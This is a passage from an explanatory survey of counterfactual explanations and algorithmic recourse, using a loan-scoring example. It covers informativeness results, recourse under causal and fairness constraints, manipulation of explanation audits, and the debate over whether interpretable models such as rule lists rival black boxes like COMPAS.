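In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther and colleagues define when an explanation reveals something about a model's other predictions. They represent what the recipient already knows as a class of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning her own result narrows this class to the models that give her that result, and the explanation narrows it further to those for which the explanation is also correct.

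Almost any explanation rules out a few models, so this isn't enough to make it useful. Günther and colleagues therefore look at what the remaining models could predict for other people. Let S be a group of people drawn at random. An explanation is informative if, for groups of some size,

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Here "F_predict on S" means the set of all combinations of predictions for the group that were possible before the explanation, and "F_explain on S" means the set of those still possible afterwards. The symbol ⊊ means the second set is strictly smaller. If the probability is 0 for groups of every size, the explanation is uninformative, and every combination of predictions for other people that was possible before is still possible.

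This requirement is easy to meet, since an explanation only has to rule out one combination of predictions for people very similar to the applicant. It still differs from fidelity, because an explanation that merely repeats the prediction agrees perfectly with the model but is uninformative.

### Valid counterfactuals and nearest ones

Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual weak if all we know is that it gets a different decision, and strong if it is also the nearest such point. They prove that weak counterfactuals are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. The result covers trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions.

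The proof relies on the fact that such models can fit any finite set of points. For any random group of people and any combination of decisions about them, a deep enough tree can reproduce those decisions and refuse the applicant. It can still approve an income of £36,000 with a debt of £8,000 by giving that point its own tiny leaf. Knowing that the bank approves this point therefore rules out no combination of decisions about the group. The proof treats the features as continuous, so a random person never has exactly the counterfactual's values. Real banks round their figures, so other people can have exactly this income and debt, and the counterfactual does reveal the decision for them.

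Weak counterfactuals become informative if the recipient knows that the model is a shallow tree. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's tree has only one condition. Her counterfactual changes only her income, so the condition must be an income cut-off between 30 and 36. She now knows that the bank approves everyone who earns more than 36, including her brother, who earns 45.

With two levels, she learns much less. Such a tree has at most four leaves. Before she got the explanation, it was possible that the tree refused her and made these three decisions:

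- approve someone who earns 25 and owes 9;
- refuse someone who earns 20 and owes 10;
- approve someone who earns 15 and owes 11.

Each of the four people needs a separate leaf, because a leaf holding two people with the same decision would also hold anyone between them. The approved point with an income of 36 would need a fifth leaf, so the counterfactual rules this combination out. The proof for deeper trees works the same way. But a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, so a counterfactual would mostly rule out very intricate combinations. The counterfactual would still count as informative, but the applicant could hardly use that information.

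An applicant can also draw conclusions about nearby points if the bank reports the counterfactual's score and she knows a limit on how quickly the score can change. In the loan formula, a change of £1,000 in either feature moves the score by at most 0.1. If she knows this, and knows that an income of 40 would give her a score of 0.2, she can conclude that she would still be approved after any further changes that total less than £2,000. An income of 36 gives a score of exactly 0, so the same reasoning gives her no margin. She can therefore be least sure about the points around the counterfactuals that require the smallest changes from her.

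A nearest counterfactual is informative however complex the model is, because every closer point must get the original decision. The applicant's nearest counterfactual, a debt of 5, is half a typical spread away from her data. If the bank guarantees that it is the nearest, she knows that the bank refuses everyone closer to her, such as a person who earns 33 and owes 7. Both banks refuse all of these people, so even a guaranteed nearest counterfactual doesn't help her tell the banks apart.

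The paper's abstract states that counterfactual explanations are uninformative on the space of differentiable functions, but the theorem shows this only for weak counterfactual explanations. Günther and colleagues justify the broader wording by arguing that in "all practical implementations" the software searches heuristically and can't guarantee the smallest distance. That is fair for common tools such as DiCE, but not for exact solvers such as MACE, which do prove that their answer is the nearest if they finish.

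A guarantee about one feature at a time isn't enough. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that no smaller rise in income alone would have worked. That guarantee covers only people who, like the applicant, owe exactly 8, and when features are continuous, a randomly drawn person has zero probability of owing exactly that amount.

### Collecting many counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove that, for arbitrarily complex models, any finite number of weak counterfactuals is uninformative about the rest of the model, because each one only requires the model to have another tiny exception somewhere. If a thousand refused applicants pooled their counterfactuals, they still couldn't rule out any combination of decisions about a new group of people.

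This result holds only if we demand certainty. If all thousand letters fitted one simple formula, the bank could still have used a completely different model with a thousand tiny exceptions, but few people would believe it. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future research.

They also don't conclude that uninformative explanations are useless, since a developer looking for bugs can benefit from a hint that is sometimes wrong. An informative explanation isn't necessarily useful either, because their definition doesn't measure how much information it contains or whether a person could extract it. The results cover only tabular data, but they apply even to honest providers who calculate everything exactly, so better software or good intentions would not remove the problem.

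### Counterfactuals far from any data

A counterfactual can be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's decision about it may be an accident of training. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) links this risk to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data, and to excessive generalisation.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose calling a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without crossing the decision boundary. Suppose a bank's model had a small island of approvals around an income of 31 and a debt of 8, where the bank had never had a customer. A counterfactual on that island would be true, because the model would approve the applicant, but unjustified, because the island contains no training cases. They give the example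 of a diagnostic tool that offers a physician an explanation not based on existing medical cases, which they consider useless and possibly dangerous.

To look for such islands around a test case, they found the nearest training case that the model correctly put in the other class. They then generated many random points within that distance of the test case and linked neighbouring points of the other class into chains. They counted points as unjustified if no chain connected them to a correctly classified training case, even after widening the search.

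They tried this on four datasets, mostly with random forests of 200 trees. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on COMPAS, the re-arrest risk tool, where on average 27% of the counterfactual points around a person were unjustified. On a small dataset of iris flowers, 41% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, but these made up only 0.05% of the points.

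An unjustified counterfactual point matters to a recipient only if the software returns it. Laugel and colleagues took the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified and ran three search methods on them, including Growing Spheres. Between 63% and 100% of the points returned were justified. On the COMPAS data, 94% to 98% were justified, so the methods seldom chose an unjustified point there, even in these risky cases.

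Logistic regression cannot have unjustified counterfactuals, because its approvals form a single connected region. But a justified counterfactual can still mislead. At the second bank, the approved point with an income of 36 and a debt of 8 lies in a small triangle of approvals that joins the main region at debts below 7. An unbroken path of approvals therefore connects it to an ordinary customer who owes 6. If that customer is in the training data and the model classifies her correctly, the counterfactual is justified, yet an income of 38 still leads to refusal.

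### Models trained to mislead an auditor

An auditor can use counterfactuals to look for discrimination. If women typically need much larger changes than men to get a loan, the model may be treating them unfairly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest model owner can defeat this check. They trained neural networks for which the usual search finds changes of similar size for both groups. After a small shift in the favoured group's data (half a year of age in one example), the same search finds much smaller changes for its members.

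"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" reports tests of four search methods on a credit dataset and on one for predicting violent crime in American communities. The models were trained so that slightly shifting an input before the search would lead to counterfactuals that required smaller changes for a favoured group. The shift made that group's changes between 1.8 and 20.1 times smaller on average. In the most extreme case, the average distance between an input and its counterfactual was about 35 both for majority-Black communities and for the others, and the shift reduced it to 1.8 for the others. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so their accuracy would be unlikely to reveal the manipulation.

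The trick exploits the search for counterfactuals, which can stop at a local minimum when it follows the gradient from a person's data. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) points out that two nearly identical starting points can lead to very different minima. The auditor wrongly assumes that the search has found roughly the smallest change that would work.

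Adding random noise to the starting point nearly removed the advantage on the crime data, reducing it to a factor of 1.2, but the model's accuracy was only 75%. Searching over fewer features also helped, as did using smaller models, but cutting the parameters to a quarter lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Slack and colleagues call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal. An exact solver wouldn't get stuck at a local minimum, but it may be too slow for large networks. The experiments covered only neural networks, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether the trick works on decision trees or rule lists, or when the owner doesn't know which search method the auditor will use.

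### Explanation cards

An honest provider can tell the recipient how far a counterfactual holds. This is the purpose of the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose. They expect a loan applicant to make three assumptions when she reads a counterfactual:

- **Monotonicity:** if saving £10,000 would be enough, saving more would be too.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice still works if other things change a little, for example because she is two years older by the time she has saved the money.
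- **Stability around the input:** the same change would also work for people similar to her.

A card shows which of these assumptions are correct, and within what limits. The main example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The bank refuses an applicant without savings and suggests that she save 100 DM. According to the card, any savings above 100 DM would work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card also shows that the bank refuses other applicants for the same reason, and would suggest the same change, if they are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 DM.

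The condition about the checking account is surprising, and the applicant would not have learned of it from the counterfactual alone. Another card, for a model that predicts incomes, recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week. It guarantees the favourable prediction only if the person doesn't go beyond a master's degree, which would matter to someone considering a doctorate.

Cards would also show the difference between the two banks. Suppose both recommend an income of £36,500, because recommending the minimum of £36,400 would leave no margin. The first bank's card could show that any income above £36,400 works, as long as her debt stays below £8,200. The second bank's card would have the same debt limit but cover only incomes between £36,400 and £37,000.

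For a decision tree, a provider can read these limits from the model. The counterfactual falls in a leaf, and the conditions on the path to that leaf define a box in which every point gets the same decision. To find who else could follow the same advice, the provider shifts this box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps the applicant's own leaf.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region around it is informative even for arbitrarily complex continuous models. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it only describes a line of points, and a random person almost never falls exactly on it. Even a tiny region satisfies the theorem, but the card then shows the applicant how little room she has. Their worked examples of counterfactual cards all use single decision trees, which are often readable anyway. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested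 whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

For more complicated models, Ignatiev and colleagues calculate what they call conjunctive counterfactuals. These specify which features to change, which to keep the same, and which can take any value without affecting the new decision.

Their example has three yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both on, or if x₃ is on, and otherwise outputs 0. At the point (1, 0, 0), where only x₁ is on, the output is 0. Switching on either x₂ or x₃ changes it to 1, so two ordinary counterfactuals, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), seem equally good. The conjunctive versions differ:

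- Switch on x₂ and keep x₁ on. The output is then 1 whatever x₃ is.
- Switch on x₃. The output is then 1 whatever x₁ and x₂ are.

The second is safer for someone who can't be sure that x₁ will stay on.

To find such explanations, their program first removes features one at a time from the set it may change, as long as some way to reverse the decision remains. This yields a small set of changes and one point with the new decision. The program then uses a solver to check whether each of the other features could take any value without undoing the new decision. If so, the feature becomes free. The order of these checks can affect which features become free. The program doesn't use distance, so the result isn't necessarily the nearest counterfactual.

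They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, with two kinds of model:

| Average per prediction | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features that must stay the same | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of features that are free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Calculation time | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

An explanation with no free features covers only a single point. This was true of 21.8% of the explanations for neural networks, but only 0.2% of those for tree ensembles. Choosing a point further from the decision boundary reduced the figure for neural networks to 11.8% and raised their share of free features to 22.2%. Even so, a person who gets an explanation from one of these networks typically has to keep most of her other features exactly as they are. The networks had at most 1,121 parameters, so the times may not carry over to larger ones.

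Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list all the closest counterfactuals, as the philosophical definition requires. This was possible only for the tree ensembles, and in 428 cases the program didn't finish within five minutes. When it finished, it found between one and 17,697 closest counterfactuals. The conjunctive method finished every time.

The added guarantee rarely required more changes. On tree ensembles, the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features than DiCE's answer in 87% of cases, although DiCE was faster. The researchers also calculated regions around DiCE's answers and found that, for 22.6% of its answers on tree ensembles, at least one recommended change was unnecessary for the new decision.

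This method is less useful for the loan, because it treats each feature as either fixed at an exact value or completely free. At both banks, the explanation with an income of £36,000 requires a debt of exactly £8,000, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A larger change in income does distinguish between them. If nobody can owe more than £20,000, the first bank can guarantee approval at an income of £60,000 whatever the debt, and the second bank can't. Calculating such a guarantee requires access to the model's internals, but an outsider who can send queries may be able to disprove a false one by finding a single refusal at that income.

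## Can the person act on a counterfactual?

A refused applicant may want to know why the bank turned her down, or what she should do before applying again. She can't always learn both from one counterfactual. Suppose the constant in the bank's formula were −0.7 instead of −1.0, and the bank took a further 0.3 off her score because of her race. She would still score −0.3, and cutting her debt to £5,000 would still get her the loan. That counterfactual is good advice but a badly misleading account of the refusal, because she would have scored 0 and got the loan if the bank had ignored her race.

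In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe a conflict between two purposes of an explanation. To justify a decision, a bank should name whatever counted most against the applicant, including things she can't change, but to advise her, it should name what she can change most easily. A program that looks only for easy changes may therefore hide that a decision depended on race, and leave people believing they could have controlled the result. If the bank used an interpretable model, anyone who could read its formula would see that race counted against the applicant.

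Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change that a person can make to get a better decision. A true counterfactual may not offer recourse, because the person may be unable to make the change it describes.

### Features that people can't change

Some features never change, such as a place of birth. Others change in one direction only, since people can gain a PhD but can't lose one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build these limits into the search:

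minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, a is a list of changes, and A(x) contains only the changes open to her. For linear classifiers, this problem can be written as an integer program. Each changeable feature has a list of permitted new values, and the solver picks at most one from each list. The chosen changes, multiplied by the model's weights, must add up to at least the amount by which her score falls short. The solver returns the combination that meets this condition and minimizes the cost function, which took under a tenth of a second in the reported experiments. Ruling out that combination of features and running the solver again gives further options.

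If no combination is enough, the solver proves it, which a trial-and-error search can't do. Suppose the refused applicant could earn at most £33,000 and couldn't get her debt below £7,000. Her best possible score would be −0.05, so she would have no recourse at this bank and would do better to try another.

An interpretable model can also leave people without a practical way to change its decision. If people can freely change every feature, a linear model that doesn't give everyone the same decision offers each person some recourse, but the change may be as drastic as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. If some features can't be changed, some people may have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues fitted several logistic regressions to data on 30,000 credit card customers, using penalties of varying strength that make the model drop features. Under the weakest penalties, every refused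 customer had some route to approval. Stronger penalties removed features that people could change, which left some customers with no route. The main obstacle was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover from an old default. A bank could spot the original feature by reading its formula, but it would need an audit like this one to learn how many people that feature shuts out.

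An audit of existing customers can miss future customers who will be unable to change the decision. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) addresses this by searching for regions of feature space in which nobody can change it.

### What a change costs the person

A possible change may still be a bad idea. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identify four assumptions that usually go unstated when someone offers a counterfactual as advice:

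- **A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.** "Raise your income" could mean finding a new job, working longer hours or waiting for a pay rise.
- **The spread of the data shows how hard a change is.** One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000.
- **Nothing else in the person's life matters.** Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one because a lender rewards long employment.
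- **The model is stable and monotonic, and only says yes or no.** Lenders also set interest rates, and the route to an expensive loan may differ from the route to a cheap one.

Rudin's objection to counterfactuals starts from how hard each change would be for the person. The best advice for a loan applicant is the change that is easiest for her, but the bank doesn't know which one that is and can't easily find out. The easiest change may also shift as she acts. She may be halfway to a pay rise when she finds it harder to get than she expected, and paying off debt may then become the better plan.

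There are two common replies. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, so that they can choose. Other researchers ask people what they can change before computing anything. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, tested what happens when a program respects such answers. They used partly artificial loan data with four features that people can generally change: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. For each simulated applicant, they ruled out some of these at random. An exhaustive search that accepted only realistic results then looked for a change that would bring approval:

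| Features the person can change | Share of people with a working option |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A faster method, based on a neural network, still found an option for 84% of people who could change only one feature. But the resulting profile was at least as typical of the data as the person's original one in only 26% of cases.

Rankings were easier to satisfy than refusals. When people ranked the four features by how hard they were to change, instead of ruling any out, the exhaustive search again found an option for 96%. But it still told between 39% and 49% of people to change the feature they ranked hardest, depending on how heavily it penalised difficult changes, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. That advice is useless to anyone who cannot change that feature. The preferences in this study were random, and real people's limits may be better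 or worse suited to the model. Still, asking people which changes are hard or impossible for them answers only part of Rudin's objection, because an honest answer can leave the program with nothing to recommend.

Both replies also reveal more of the model. If the refused applicant knows that the bank uses a linear formula with only income and debt, she can draw the whole decision boundary from two offers, "£36,000 with your present debt" and "£5,000 of debt with your present income", because two points determine a straight line. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan expect firms to resist giving out many options for this reason. They point out that a lender could respect people's autonomy by tailoring its advice to their health, families and plans, but that collecting this data would invade their privacy.

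A lender willing to publish an interpretable model can let people explore it. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for doing this with additive models like the one for pneumonia. Users set how hard each feature is to change, which values they would accept and how many features a plan may alter. An integer program then finds the best plan that fits these settings. In a test with 41 crowd workers and an imaginary loan, people preferred these plans to generic ones. Some were also puzzled by odd patterns they noticed in the model. Nobody had to carry out a plan, so the test can't show whether the preferred plans were more achievable.

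The loan formula also lets the applicant adjust her plan if one change becomes harder to make. If her pay stops rising at £34,000, she can work out that she is still 0.1 short and that paying off £1,000 of debt would close the gap. An applicant with only the original counterfactual would have to go back to the bank for a new one.

### When one change affects another feature

The bank will lend to the applicant at an income of £36,000 only if her debt stays the same. If she reaches that income by taking a course that adds £1,000 to her debt, she scores −0.1 and the bank refuses her again.

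Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest approved point. They use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. In their example, someone has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, and a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a rise in salary also raises the balance. The calculation has three steps:

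1. **Abduction:** work out the part of the balance that salary doesn't account for. Here it is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. **Action:** set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a $10,000 rise is enough, instead of the $25,000 in the counterfactual. Side effects can also work against people. If a team moves a rice field uphill to reach the higher altitude in a counterfactual, the temperature will also fall, and the predicted harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if those features don't influence any others.

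They then tried the method on German credit data. The ordinary counterfactual for one 32-year-old man amounted to waiting six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and ask to borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort to follow than the causal advice when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Using an interpretable model therefore doesn't remove the problem. These percentages depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on equations they fitted to the data, and other equations would have given different figures.

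The main weakness of causal recourse is that it depends on having the right equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, and proposes choosing actions that will probably succeed instead. The applicant may know more than the bank about her own case, such as the price of the course. If she also has the formula, she can work out before she enrols that she would need a job paying £38,000 to make up for the extra debt.

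### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

The applicant could also borrow £3,000 from her sister to pay off part of her recorded debt. Her score would rise to 0 and the bank would approve her, although she would owe as much as before and be no more likely to repay. A course in budgeting might make her a safer borrower without changing her score.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), by König and colleagues, argues that recommended actions should improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. This is stricter than Karimi and colleagues' requirement, because a causal model of the features may show how to get approved without showing what makes people repay. The gap between prediction and outcome is just as much a problem for linear models. Ustun and colleagues list the changes that would get one 28-year-old approved by a logistic regression,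 including having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none and using slightly more of the available credit. A loan officer who read the model would probably question a positive weight on late payments, but someone who received only the list couldn't see that weight.

Such advice can also stop working if many people follow it. If many applicants move their debts to relatives, recorded debt will predict repayment less well, and the bank will have a reason to retrain its model.

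### Offers that expire

Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Paying off a debt or getting a better job can take months, so the model may change before the applicant has finished. If the bank changes the constant in its formula from −1.0 to −1.1, raising her income to £36,000 or cutting her debt to £5,000 gives a score of −0.1, and both offers fail. She now needs an income of £38,000 or a debt of £4,000.

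Offers can also fail when the bank switches to another model that is about as good. For example, a rival formula might have weights of 0.04 for income and −0.12 for debt, and a constant of −0.5. It gives the average applicant 0.38 instead of 0.4, and the refused applicant −0.26 instead of −0.3. Cutting her debt to £5,000 would still get her approved, but raising her income to £36,000 would give her a score of −0.02, leaving her £500 short of the income she needs.

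In the credit card experiment, models with nearly the same test error differed widely in how much refused customers would have to change. Ustun and colleagues measured the size of a change by how far it moves someone in the population's ranking on the feature that changes most. The median was 20 percentile points under one penalty and 39 under another. A bank that chose between these models by accuracy alone could almost double the change it requires of refused customers without noticing.

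Robust methods try to protect people by looking for a change that works under every model in some range. To guard against a constant as low as −1.1, the applicant would have to aim for a debt of £4,000 from the start. This protection increases the distance by a third on either route, from 0.5 to 0.67 typical spreads for debt and from 0.6 to 0.8 for income. If the weight on income might also fall to 0.045, she would need an income of about £42,200, which would take twice the original pay rise. A wider range makes the offer safer but requires her to do more, perhaps for a change in the model that never happens.

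Even then, the range may be too narrow. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports tests of leading robust methods on data that shifted over time. Their recommendations failed more often as time passed and were more fragile when the trend was stronger.

The bank could instead give the loan to any applicant who makes the recommended change, even if its model has changed since. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should require this by treating a counterfactual as a promise. Such a rule moves the risk from the applicant to the bank, which may have to lend to someone its new model classifies as unsafe. An expiry date would limit that risk, and the applicant would at least know how long she has.

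A published formula can still go out of date. An applicant who compares the old formula with the new one can see that only the constant has changed and that she needs another £2,000 of income. But this helps her little if she has already turned down a job that paid £38,000 because £36,000 seemed enough.

### Training the model to give better counterfactuals

Most recourse methods accept the model as it is. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change how the model learns, so that its counterfactuals become more realistic and easier to act on. During training, their program repeatedly searches for counterfactuals of some of the training cases and uses them in this objective:

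minimise prediction error + λ₁ × divergence + λ₂ × adversarial error + λ₃ × regularisation

The divergence term pushes the model to give higher scores to real members of the desired class than to the artificial points the search has found. The adversarial term uses counterfactuals from early in the search, which have hardly moved from the original, and penalises the model if it no longer classifies them correctly. The last term keeps the training stable. If people can't change a feature, such as age, the program ignores differences in that feature when it calculates the divergence, which tends to make the model rely more on the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers under certain assumptions about the data.

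Altmeyer and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training of a small neural network. On three of four real tabular datasets, the counterfactuals were about 10% closer to real cases of the desired class, and the fourth showed no clear change. With age held fixed, the average distance to a counterfactual fell by 66% on one credit dataset and by 44% on housing data. On another credit dataset it rose by 18%, probably because realistic counterfactuals were further away than unrealistic ones. The search also failed more often on that dataset, reaching the desired class in 74% of cases instead of all of them. They note that longer searches can raise this share.

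The trained network is still a black box, and protecting age doesn't protect features that stand in for it, such as the length of someone's credit history. The network stopped using age on the second credit dataset, but its measured sensitivity to age rose on the first, where the distance fell most. The designer of a small linear model can leave age out and check the remaining features one by one, though these may also stand in for age.

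### Who gets recourse?

The same model's decisions can be much harder to change for one group than for another. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. The median change young adults needed to be approved was 14 percentile points under the first model and 66 under the second. In another experiment, they left gender out of a logistic regression, but the change needed still differed between men and women with the same real outcome and similar predicted risk.

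These audits assume that everyone can change the same features. Budde and colleagues dropped that assumption in a simulation where each person could change only two. They assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to income or any other feature, but they made it affect which two features a person was likely to be able to change. Racial gaps then appeared in how much effort the advice required and how realistic it was. Women already needed more effort than men in this dataset, and non-white women now fared worst. The racial gap came from people's circumstances, so it would not have shown up in the formula or in an audit that assumed everyone could change every feature.

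Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, try to make the explanations themselves fairer. They want similar individuals to receive similar advice, and different groups to receive equally effective advice and the same number of options. These aims can conflict, so they balance them using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They report that on three datasets the method achieved both individual and group fairness while keeping the counterfactuals realistic and close to the originals.

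Their method is meant for models that are already fair, and it could hide the unfairness of one that isn't. If women need a £6,000 pay rise for a model to approve them and comparable men need only £2,000, the bank could make its letters consistent by recommending £6,000 to everyone, but the model would still approve any man who got the smaller rise.

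## Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

A refused applicant can usually learn more from the bank's formula than from a counterfactual. But the bank may fear that a formula short enough to publish will predict repayment less well than a complicated model. It would then turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't. Many researchers believe that, in general, the easier a model is to read, the less accurate it is. Rudin calls the idea that this trade-off necessarily exists a myth. Her claim is limited to structured data, which means tables, with meaningful features such as income or number of past arrests. She writes that when such data is well prepared, complex classifiers such as neural networks and boosted trees often perform no better than logistic regression or a rule list.

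When a readable kind of model is a special case of a more flexible kind, the best flexible model fits the training data at least as well as the best readable one. For example, linear formulas are a special case of additive models, so the best additive model fits at least as well as the best linear one. But the readable model can be more accurate on new cases, because the flexible one may have learned quirks of the training data. Tests on new cases are therefore needed to measure how much accuracy a readable model loses, if any.

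### A chart without data

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, popularised the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a chart in its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that it is not based on data and that its axes have no units. A chart based on data would depend on which algorithms were compared. If CART, from 1984, were compared with a neural network from 2018, the difference in accuracy would partly reflect 34 years of progress in algorithms.

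Rudin also objects that the chart seems to describe one fixed dataset, whereas in real projects analysts look at the results, correct the data and fit the model again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including fires and explosions in manholes. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. The most accurate models they found were sparse ones with meaningful features. This is good evidence that readable models help during development, but weaker evidence about the final model, since a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on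 the result.

The FICO challenge of 2018 is closer to the loan example. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build and explain a black box that predicted credit default. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model, which needed no separate explanation, and won the competition's Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on this data. The features were presumably already meaningful, so her claim covers this case.

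### COMPAS and the three-rule list

The most famous case in this debate is COMPAS, Equivant's secret tool for estimating the risk of re-arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the tool returns a score from 1 to 10. American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed the formula and found that it did not seem to depend linearly on age, although its creator had stated that it did.

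The three-rule list for Broward County uses only age, sex and number of prior offences. Angelino and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS by counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest within two years. In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so the lists and COMPAS were effectively tied.

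In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS with even less, a logistic regression on age and number of prior convictions. They also asked 400 people online to predict re-arrest from short descriptions of defendants, and these people did nearly as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that experiment with similar results and added a logistic regression of their own. These are the figures for Broward County:

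| Who or what predicts | Information used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always predicts "no re-arrest" | None | 52% |
| People online, told after each case whether they were right | Five facts | 64% |
| COMPAS | Answers to a long questionnaire | 65–66% |
| CORELS rule lists | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| Dressel and Farid's model | Age, prior convictions | 67% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | The same five facts | 68% |

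The samples differ slightly, so accuracy gaps of one or two percentage points mean little. The low accuracy of every method in the table is more striking. None is right about more than 68% of people, perhaps because so much of what leads to an arrest happens after the prediction.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin classes it as secret but not complicated. A short list that matches COMPAS has therefore matched another fairly simple model, which doesn't show that a short list can match the best black box.

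Wang, Han, Rudin and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, 2020) compared black-box and interpretable models on criminal records from Broward County and Kentucky. The models predicted six types of crime over six months and over two years. The black boxes were not significantly better on any of these twelve problems, and several interpretable models beat COMPAS. Models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, so a court that buys a national tool may lose accuracy whether or not the tool is interpretable.

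Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how well they rank people by risk. In data on violent re-arrest, which happened to 11% of defendants, Lin and colleagues found that COMPAS and their logistic regression were both right 89% of the time. Predicting that nobody will be re-arrested is also right 89% of the time. Researchers therefore also use the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who doesn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. When Lin and colleagues gave their model ten more facts about each person in two other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed but its ranking improved. A three-rule list could similarly match a richer model's accuracy but be worse at identifying the people most in need of supervision.

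In daily use, a longer questionnaire is more likely to contain typing errors, a weakness that tests may miss. Rudin notes that such errors are common in COMPAS surveys. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of surveys (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. A list with three features would contain one about 3% of the time.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's technical reason for expecting readable models to do well takes its name from *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used the title for situations in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

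{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L(f) is the average error (or other loss) of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model that minimizes L, and θ is the tolerance. If the bank's best decision tree misclassifies 10% of past loans and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 11%. Such sets can be large even for small problems. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment that produced 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from the COMPAS data, using only six yes-or-no features.

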